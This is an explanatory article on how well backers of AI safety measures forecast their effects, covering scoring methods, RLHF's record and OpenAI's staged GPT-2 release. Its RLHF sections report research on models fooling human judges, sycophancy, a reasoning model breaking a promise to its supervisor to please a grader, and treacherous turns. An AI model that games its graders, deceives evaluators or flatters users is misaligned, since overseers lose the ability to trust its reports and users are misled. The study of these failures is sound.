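# How well proponents of AI safety and policy measures forecast their effects

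## What counts as a forecast of a measure's effect, and how to grade it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and governments that regulate it have adopted many measures meant to make it safer. Some are technical, such as training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. Others are laws, public pledges by companies, or decisions about who may use a new system and when. Proponents often said what these measures would achieve, and enough time has passed to compare some of their statements with what happened.

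Jack Clark has graded forecasts from his own work. He was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Five years later, in issue 375 of his newsletter *Import AI*, he wrote that the misuses OpenAI had listed did occur, but mostly much later and with far better systems. He concluded that people who think about AI risks have "a poor record" of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms. He added that this is a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now.

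The admission carries some weight because Clark was judging his own side, but it is one participant's impression, with no tally to support it. It also concerns only forecasts of harm, which are half of the case for a measure. The other half is that the measure will reduce the harm, and checking that requires knowing what would have happened without it. Clark suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it. He may be right, but there is no way to test this.

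### Terms

A measure is a technical method, release decision, company pledge or law that people adopt to make AI safer. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, uses the broader term "intervention" for anything intended to bring about change. A proponent is a person or body that argued for a measure when it was adopted, whatever their side in the debate. A company that defends publishing its models and a campaigner who wants them kept private are both proponents.

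An effect forecast is a statement, made at or before adoption, of what a measure will change, by how much or by when. Economists who study regulation have long struggled with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the measure. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) compared what American agencies expected their rules to cost with what the rules did cost. They point out that before adoption, an analyst has to model the world both with and without the rule. Afterwards, the analyst can observe the world with the rule, but the world without it is still hypothetical. So even a careful retrospective assessment depends partly on what the analyst believes would have happened anyway.

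Four technical terms recur in debates over AI measures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

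### Which statements are forecasts

Suppose a legislator backs a law that requires AI developers to report serious accidents. She makes an effect forecast if she says that repeat accidents will fall by a third within two years, because developers will learn from one another's reports. Her hope that the law will build trust is not a forecast, and neither is an opening clause that gives the law's purpose as protecting the public, since drafters can state an aim while doubting that the law will meet it.

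Warnings are harder to classify. "Without this law there will be a disaster by 2030" predicts what will happen without the measure. It becomes a forecast of the measure's effect only when somebody adds that the law will prevent the disaster or make it less likely by some amount. Once the law passes, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

A grader has to know what a figure was for and which version of the measure it described. Harrington and colleagues found that some official cost figures were meant as upper bounds, so a lower actual cost did not show that the agency had guessed badly. In other cases, the agency changed the rule after preparing the estimate.

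It is safest to take claims from documents written when a measure was adopted, rather than from memory or opponents' summaries. Harrington and colleagues ran into problems with both. They consulted more than 50 environmental experts, several of whom were sure there was detailed evidence that particular rules had cost more or less than estimated. For several of those rules, the researchers could not find it. They also describe a well-known argument that the government overestimates costs, based on American limits on sulphur dioxide. Early estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton and permits later traded at about $150, but the $1,500 figure had come from industry. For their own comparison, the researchers used only the regulating agencies' estimates, since companies facing a rule have a motive to exaggerate its cost.

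Vague forecasts remain a problem even when graders go back to the documents. A claim that a measure "will help" comes true if the measure helps at all, so a good grade is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill.

### Six points and four verdicts

The accident-reporting law can serve to show what there is to check.

| Point | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Did things move the way the proponent said? | Repeat accidents fell |
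| Size | Did they move by about as much? | The fall was roughly a third |
| Timing | Did it happen by the stated date? | It took two years or less |
| Mechanism | Did the change come about in the stated way? | Developers read the reports and fixed the same faults |
| Side effects | Did the measure do anything the forecast left out or ruled out? | Some firms stopped looking for accidents, to avoid reporting them |
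| Compliance | Did people do what the measure required? | Developers filed their reports |

Clark's complaint is about timing and size. The other points matter because a forecast can be right about the result and wrong about whether the measure caused it. If accidents fell because developers had moved to a safer design for commercial reasons, the legislator would have predicted the number correctly even though her law had no effect. The UK government asks its evaluators similar questions: whether the expected outcomes occurred and to what extent, whether the intervention caused them, what would have happened without it, whether staff delivered it as intended, and what other effects it had. It also tells them to write out a "theory of change", the chain of steps from the action to the intended result, with the assumptions at each step. A grader can then use it to see which step failed.

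A forecast of a law's effect is partly a forecast of whether people will obey it. If a proponent predicts that a law will work and everybody ignores it, the forecast was wrong, even if the law would have worked had people obeyed. Harrington and colleagues grade forecasts this way. Where a rule cost less than expected because few firms complied, they count the cost as overestimated, and they note that the benefits were overestimated too.

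The grade also depends on which quantity the grader picks. In one of their invented cases, an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each and to cut emissions by 7,500 units in all, which is about $2,670 a unit. There turn out to be 200 plants, each spends $100,000, and the total cut is 5,000 units. The agency overestimated the cost per plant by a factor of two, got the total cost of $20 million exactly right, and underestimated the cost per unit, which came to $4,000. A critic and a defender could each cite accurate figures from this case, so before looking at the result, the grader should settle on the quantity that the proponent named.

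A forecast is borne out if the evidence agrees with it on every point it specified. It is partly borne out if only some of those points held, for instance when the change went in the predicted direction but was much smaller or came much later than forecast. It is not borne out if the main effect did not appear or went the other way. Where a proponent gave a number, a sensible default is the margin that Harrington and colleagues used. They called an estimate accurate if the outcome fell within its stated error bounds or within 25% of the estimate.

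The remaining verdict is that a claim cannot be graded, either because it is too vague or because the available observations would be the same whether it was true or false. This verdict should count as neither a mild failure nor a mild success.

How firm a verdict can be depends on the comparison behind it. The best evidence comes from a comparison with a similar group that the measure did not affect. When a rule takes effect for everyone on the same day, no such group exists, but evaluators can compare the outcome with a prediction of what would have happened without the rule. According to the UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, this may show whether there was an effect but may not measure its size precisely. A simple before-and-after comparison is weaker still, especially with only one reading on each side, because other things could have caused the difference.

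### Scoring forecasts that carry a probability

Some forecasters give a probability, and then arithmetic can do part of the grading. The usual tool comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that a forecaster could not improve by saying something other than what he believed. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score of one forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his version runs from 0 to 2, double the modern one.)

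Suppose the legislator makes three forecasts about her law. She gives an 80% chance that every large developer will file a report in the first year, a 60% chance that the regulator will publish a summary, and a 10% chance that some developer will leave the country. Every large developer files a report, the regulator doesn't publish a summary, and no developer leaves. Her scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. They average about 0.14, with most of the penalty coming from the summary forecast. Forecasting 50% each time would have given her a worse average of 0.25.

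A forecaster minimizes her expected Brier score by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes the chance of an event is q but announces p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Announcing q makes the first term zero. She can't change the second term, which depends on the question and is 0.25 for a coin toss but about 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance. For that reason, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that Brier scores from sets of questions with different base rates are not comparable.

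Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, used the Brier score to grade experts' median forecasts of when AI would manage 32 narrow tasks. The result was 0.19, which he called fairly good. By his count, 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible in time. Someone who had known that overall rate in advance and said 31% for every task would have scored about 0.21, so the experts did only slightly better. Levermore also says that his rulings on which tasks counted were somewhat subjective, and he put the plausible range at 7 to 15. The forecasts were also about events, not the effects of a measure. Speeches in favour of a bill seldom contain a probability or a clear yes-or-no outcome, so the Brier score is useful for only a minority of effect forecasts.

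### Rare harms

Many AI measures aim to prevent disasters that have never happened, and even a precise forecast of such a measure's effect is nearly impossible to check. Suppose a proponent says that a measure will cut the yearly risk of some disaster from 1% to 0.5%, and five years then pass without one. The chance of this was 0.995⁵, or 97.5%, if the claim is true, and 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, if the measure did nothing. The evidence favours the claim by the ratio of these chances, about 1.03. Someone who had given the claim a 50% chance of being true should now give it just under 51%. It would take more than 450 years without the disaster for the evidence to favour the claim by ten to one.

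A disaster would be only a little more informative. A year with one would halve the odds that the claim is true, which would move the same person from 50% to 33%.

Long track records do not solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports it. The other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Under the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead. It would still take about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Paleka and colleagues show the same weakness with 100 questions, 50 about coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster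 with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the coin tosses scores about 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events and moderate skill on the coin tosses gets a better score, about 0.10.

Earthquake researchers have the same difficulty. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before anyone looks at the observations, whether the expected amount of data would be enough to tell two forecasts apart. This practice is worth copying. The paper's trials use between 2,000 and 20,000 forecast cells, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an earthquake, and AI policy has far fewer cases. For the measure that halves a 1% risk, the check shows on the day of adoption that five years of data will not be enough to grade the claim about the final harm, whatever happens in those years.

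A measure's intermediate effects may be easier to grade than its final one. If a measure is supposed to prevent a disaster by keeping thieves away from a dangerous model, attempted break-ins and failed security tests are common enough to count. Those counts can show whether the measure kept thieves away, but not whether doing so halved the risk of disaster.

### Harms that never came

In a Harvard Kennedy School discussion of forecasting, Juliette Kayyem argued that disaster officials should judge success by the harm avoided. If 4,000 people die where 100,000 might have, the difference is the achievement. This method works when the disaster does strike, because someone can measure the storm or flood and estimate what it would have done to an unprepared city.

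If no disaster occurs after a measure is adopted, there is no baseline for calculating the measure's effect. The danger may have been real and the measure may have prevented the disaster. There may never have been much danger, so that even a good measure had little to prevent. Or the danger may have been real and the measure useless, and the disaster didn't happen by luck. Proponents will tend to favor the first explanation and critics the second, but the absence of a disaster is consistent with all three.

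Other evidence can sometimes help distinguish a measure that prevented harm from a false alarm. Records of blocked attempts show that somebody was trying. Harm in places without the measure suggests that the danger was real, provided those places are otherwise similar. If an equally capable system later circulates freely and little damage follows, that suggests a false alarm, though the delay may have prevented damage by giving people time to prepare.

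## Training models on human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages. This differs from doing what a user asks, so a model with no further training may invent facts, produce abuse or ignore the request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known attempt to fix this. Its developers published their aims and first results, so there is more evidence for grading it than for most AI safety measures.

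### How it works

Some tasks are hard to specify but easy to judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores the robot's attempt from its sensor readings, and a rough formula may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. But most people can say which of two attempts looks better.

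Their experiments used simulated robots and Atari video games. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one or called them equal. A neural network called a reward model then learned to score clips in a way that would explain those choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the total scores of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

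P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

A clip's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. Clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the model. The penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. If the reward model puts A one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B. People sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any choice was random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

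The last step is reinforcement learning. The system acts, the reward model scores what it does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward model stands in for the human judges, who see only a tiny share of the system's behaviour. In the 2017 experiments, all the steps ran at once, with people continually judging the system's latest behaviour. The researchers found that these new comparisons kept the system from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

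Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to its large language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of 40 contractors produced the human data. GPT-3 first learned to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked different answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its answers.

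Each step in this process depends on an assumption. The first is that people can recognise a good answer and will choose it. The second is that the reward model can predict which answers people would choose in comparisons nobody has made. The third is that training will raise the scores by producing better answers, rather than answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### First results and the claims to grade

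In 2017, Christiano and colleagues sought a training method that could handle tasks people can judge but not necessarily demonstrate, learn from people without expertise, scale to large problems and take up little of people's time. They also expressed a larger hope, writing that if people could communicate their actual objectives to AI systems, it would be "a significant step" towards addressing fears that those systems will pursue the wrong ones. The four aims are specific enough to check, but the larger claim is conditional and hard to grade.

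The experiments met these goals on a modest scale. The system learned most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, and people judged less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. For each simulated robot task, the researchers collected 700 comparisons, which took 35 minutes to an hour at three to five seconds each. On some tasks, training on human feedback produced better results than training on the true score. The researchers also used about an hour of feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it was unclear how to write a scoring formula.

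OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also reported a failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the judges, so training rewarded the behavior.

Contractors preferred the answers of the largest version of the language model InstructGPT to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it did no better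 on two tests of social bias. At first the training made the model worse at some standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of that loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

After leaving OpenAI, Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post in which he defended his decision to work on the method and described what he had expected of it. Together these documents contain four claims worth grading, though some were written at the time and others recalled later.

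| Claim | Where it is on record | When somebody wrote it down |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF would make models follow people's intentions | Christiano and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues | 2017 and 2022, with the first results |
| It would fail where people cannot judge outputs | OpenAI's announcement; Christiano's retrospective | 2017 for an example; 2023 for the general expectation |
| It would add little to commercial AI progress | Christiano's retrospective and the replies to it | 2023, after ChatGPT's release |
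| A version for language models would be ready by mid-2018 | Christiano's retrospective | 2023, about five years after the date had passed |

### Following intentions

The forecast that RLHF would make models follow intentions was correct for everyday requests. The contractors who supplied the training data preferred InstructGPT at a high rate, and a separate group preferred it at about the same rate, so the result did not depend on those particular contractors. The model also followed instructions for requests that were rare in its training, such as summarising computer code. Ouyang and colleagues were fairly modest in their forecast. They called the method "a promising direction" and listed remaining faults, including a tendency to miss false premises in a question.

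RLHF's measured benefit depends on the baseline. The 85% figure compares InstructGPT with a model that had no instruction training. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate good answers, where 50% would have been a tie. This smaller but still clear advantage is the better measure of what the human comparisons and reinforcement learning added. Christiano himself thinks people overestimate RLHF's practical effect relative to the training developers would otherwise have used.

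Recent evidence on this point is mixed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), industry reports have found that most of a model's safety-relevant behaviours are already in place after imitation training. The report's own work, which included 318 training runs, found that the imitation-trained model predicts which behaviours will appear, but that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how often they appear.

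Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. People still have to judge how a model should behave. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (2026), 张雅琦 (Zhang Yaqi) reported a podcast discussion in which John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of InstructGPT's developers, explained why the teams that refine models after their initial training need so many people. He said that somebody has to decide what the model ought to do in countless situations.

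Developers have also moved beyond simple comparisons. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, in areas they had not trained on and under adversarial pressure. This supports the wider idea behind RLHF that rewarding good behaviour in some situations can produce it in others.

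### Outputs that people cannot judge

Christiano says he has believed since 2015 that simple versions of this approach would run into difficulties and might not work at all. One reason was that the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate. The other was that a system might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to correct it, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. He had long been interested in possible remedies, such as using AI assistants to help people judge difficult work. He says he built RLHF partly to get other researchers to take these problems seriously, because before 2017 most of them thought training on human judgements was too expensive to be worth discussing.

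OpenAI's 2017 description of the robot hand supports this recollection. It shows that the developers knew at the time that a system could learn to fool its judges, but not how serious or widespread they expected the problem to be. Without such a record, the recollection would deserve some suspicion, since it is easy to misremember having foreseen a problem that later became famous.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sorted a long list of known problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the training that uses the reward model. They also separated problems that better engineering might fix from those that would require a different approach. The second group included two of Christiano's concerns, that people cannot evaluate difficult tasks well and that they can be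 misled.

Researchers have measured one form of this, called sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In human comparisons of the kind used to train reward models, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF can't be the only cause.

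The closest test of Christiano's worry is probably *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to hard reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made the model better at convincing people that its answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

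In April 2025, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

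The GPT-4o case fits the forecast somewhat loosely, because the users who liked the flattery were not judging anything too hard for them to evaluate. They rated answers one at a time, by how each one felt, and those ratings were a poor guide to what they would want from an assistant over weeks of use. Training on approval therefore causes problems well before models' work becomes too hard for people to judge.

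The treacherous turn is harder to test, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for something that might contribute to it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they examined whether a model does the right thing because its developers want it or because it expects a reward. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two when the grader (the process that scores the model's outputs) rewards exactly what the developers want. The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about the grader by training each copy on synthetic articles and textbooks written as though its belief were true. Stating the belief in a prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise the test.

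In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. For a version of o3 from late in training, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%, a gap of 78 points. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The gap also grew during training when averaged over 14 evaluations of trivial coding style choices. It changed comparatively little when neither of the two conflicting authorities was the grader, so training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular and not to authority in general.

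*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a cruder case. When a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, the model answered 4.

The result concerns reinforcement learning against a judge in general, rather than RLHF in particular, because the versions of o3 came from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training, and the documents described an automated grader rather than a panel of people. It also may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was a single attempt made during a training course, so it can't settle whether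 o3 is unusual or the effect is hard to reproduce.

Christiano correctly forecast the direction of the effect. People do approve of bad outputs, and models do learn to produce what people approve of. His stronger suggestion, that simple RLHF might be totally unworkable for very capable systems, is still unresolved. He never put a date on it, and in 2023 he wrote that it was very unclear whether the difficulties would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society, so almost any results so far would be consistent with his view.

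The good results from Jagadeesh and colleagues do not refute it either. They come from benchmarks, and Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may do well on alignment benchmarks for the wrong reasons. If the gains reflect a real change in the model, they should persist when the model believes that nobody is grading it, which can be tested.

### Commercial progress

Some people who worried about AI opposed RLHF research because they thought it would make AI more useful and profitable, and so bring dangerous systems sooner. Christiano replied in his retrospective that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, that other tricks could fix obvious faults, and that companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it mattered to them. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work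 on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

The post appeared in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published it, wrote that he was very confused by the claim. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. His best guess was that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and that most of its success was due to RLHF.

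They disagreed partly about how much ChatGPT mattered. Christiano found an extra $10 billion in investment implausible until he learned that Habryka was counting all AI investment, including spending inside companies like Google and Microsoft. Habryka put that total at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of it, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree to that. He thought a lasting increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year increase by less than a week. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

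Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does, and thought each dollar might count three to five times as much. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

They also disagreed about what RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation, including on the outputs that reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. He thought ChatGPT took off because anyone could use it, it was built for conversation, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. In his view, the effect would have been very similar if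 OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue.

Other commenters were less sure. One had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with unimpressive results, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released only days earlier. The two davinci models may have differed in ways unrelated to RLHF, such as their training data, so comparing them doesn't reliably show the effect of RLHF.

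In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, began insulting and threatening users. Habryka saw this as new evidence, because Microsoft seemed to have trained Sydney by imitation and without RLHF, and he described the outcome as "economically unviable". If so, RLHF might determine whether a company can sell a product. A commenter objected that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, noting that it repeated itself in a way that other models without RLHF did not. Someone else suggested that average performance was the wrong measure, because two methods might give similar answers to ordinary questions but behave very differently when users try to provoke them, and companies care a lot about how their models respond to provocation.

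That last point is the strongest on Habryka's side, because it would explain how the davinci models could look alike in ordinary tests while Sydney behaved so badly. But it does not show that more careful imitation training would have failed.

The claim that RLHF would add little to commercial progress cannot be graded, partly because nobody in the exchange produced a forecast from before 2020. Habryka recalled earlier conversations in which Christiano had thought a commercial effect as large as ChatGPT's quite unlikely, but added that he might be misremembering. Christiano said his position was, and still is, that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later and that doing it early was useful. "Little" is also vague enough to cover a few days or a few weeks. The estimates are not directly comparable either, because the few days are for Christiano's own work over several years, while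 the figures in weeks are for the release of one product.

Christiano also thought that most of the benefit of any delay would have been cancelled, even if Habryka's number were right. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Nobody can observe what would have happened without RLHF, so neither this argument nor the size of the delay can be checked directly.

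### Timing

Christiano's clearest error was in predicting his own schedule. In 2017 he planned to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018, and to have a first prototype of a more ambitious method, in which AI systems help people make judgements, around the end of 2018. He says both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. An early attempt in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up, and a larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed the first language-model project in 2019.

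The dates roughly agree with his figure. A plan made in mid-2017 to finish by mid-2018 would have allowed about 12 months, and 2.5 times that is 30 months, which ends in late 2019. An overrun of 150% is far outside the 25% margin that Harrington and colleagues allowed, so the forecast is not borne out on timing. The evidence is his recollection, with no dated plan to check it against, but he had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing number. Optimistic schedules are common in all kinds of projects. This one also concerned when the method would be ready, so it doesn't directly show how well he predicted its effects.

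He made a larger mistake about scale. In the replies to his post, he wrote that he had expected techniques such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to start working in an interesting way with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He was off by a factor of about 100. He considered this the best argument against the value of his early work, because researchers could have worked on something else until larger models were available.

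### Why reward-seeking may spread

Researchers are starting to work out when reinforcement learning will make a trait more common, which could eventually let them forecast side effects before a training run starts. The basic idea comes from population genetics. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the push a behaviour gets from each batch of training is proportional to π × Ā, where π is the share of outputs that show the behaviour and Ā, its advantage, is how much better than average those outputs score. A behaviour that appears in 1% of outputs and has an advantage of 2 gets a push of 0.02, in units set by the training recipe, while one that appears in half of outputs and has an advantage of only 0.1 gets 0.05. A rare behaviour can therefore score far above average and still spread slowly at first.

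A trait can also spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulation where the reward depends only on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany high-quality actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer. Training could not change the frequency of a trait that no action displayed at the start.

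Reward-seeking may have an advantage because it is useful on almost every task. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model from earlier in 2026, compares it with skills that work on only one kind of task. On a single task, reward-seeking wins out if it gets more reward from the start, or if the model gets better at it quickly enough to catch up. With many kinds of task, what the model learns about pleasing the grader on one can carry over to the others. In simulations, when tasks were varied enough, reward-seeking came to dominate even if it was very rare at first. The result depends on some admittedly unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is also thinking about the grader.

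When a model has learned the wrong lesson, developers usually try to correct it by adding training situations in which the wrong lesson and the right one lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score well in the new situations too. If the toy model is right, the added variety could even make reward-seeking more likely.

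*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal account of the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. The debate about why traits spread has so far rested mainly on qualitative arguments, and they want measurements that could test these. They also hope to find out which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

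## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In a staged release, a developer publishes a weaker version of a model first, watches what people do with it, and then decides whether to publish a stronger one. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, though it usually took a few tries. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

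### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four malicious uses that the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI published a much smaller model and withheld the full version, its training code and its data. The list gave no dates, probabilities or estimates of damage, so a grader can check whether these misuses appeared, but not whether they were as early or as harmful as OpenAI expected.

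The post was clearer about what withholding the model would achieve. OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild GPT-2 and publish their own copy, but believed that withholding it would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give AI researchers more time to discuss the implications. It did not forecast that the delay would prevent any particular harm. It also hoped to provide a case study in how to publish risky research. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right.

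Staff also had other reasons for the staged release. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who remembered people telling him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. He also called the decision partly symbolic, because he thought publication habits had to start changing before models became really dangerous. In January 2019 he and his colleagues had read a post in which Google named writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use of a similar system. They expected Google to publish in the normal way and wanted to shape the discussion first.

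### Four releases in nine months

At first it was unclear whether OpenAI would ever release the full model. In a May update, OpenAI introduced the term "staged release", which it defined as releasing a family of models gradually, with time after each stage to evaluate the effects.

| Parameters | Public release in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | None reported |
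| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI planned to draw on its own tests, signs of how people were using the models already released, and studies by outside partners with access to the larger models when making each release decision. In May it also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size and how soon others would build an equivalent. It judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full version, and thought many groups could already train something similar.

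The credibility scores come from partners at Cornell University, who asked people to rate GPT-2's text. In an earlier Cornell study, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate a propaganda operation, so the 72% does not measure the credibility of the model's raw output.

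Increasing the model from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters raised its credibility score by only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the previous increase in size. In its November post, OpenAI said this small gain made it more inclined to publish the full model. That reasoning is sensible for a single decision, but a developer who compares each model only with the previous one can justify any release if the steps are small enough. Without a score for the smallest model, nobody can say how much more convincing the public versions became between February and November.

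Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 by training it further on texts selected for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but not that any had done so.

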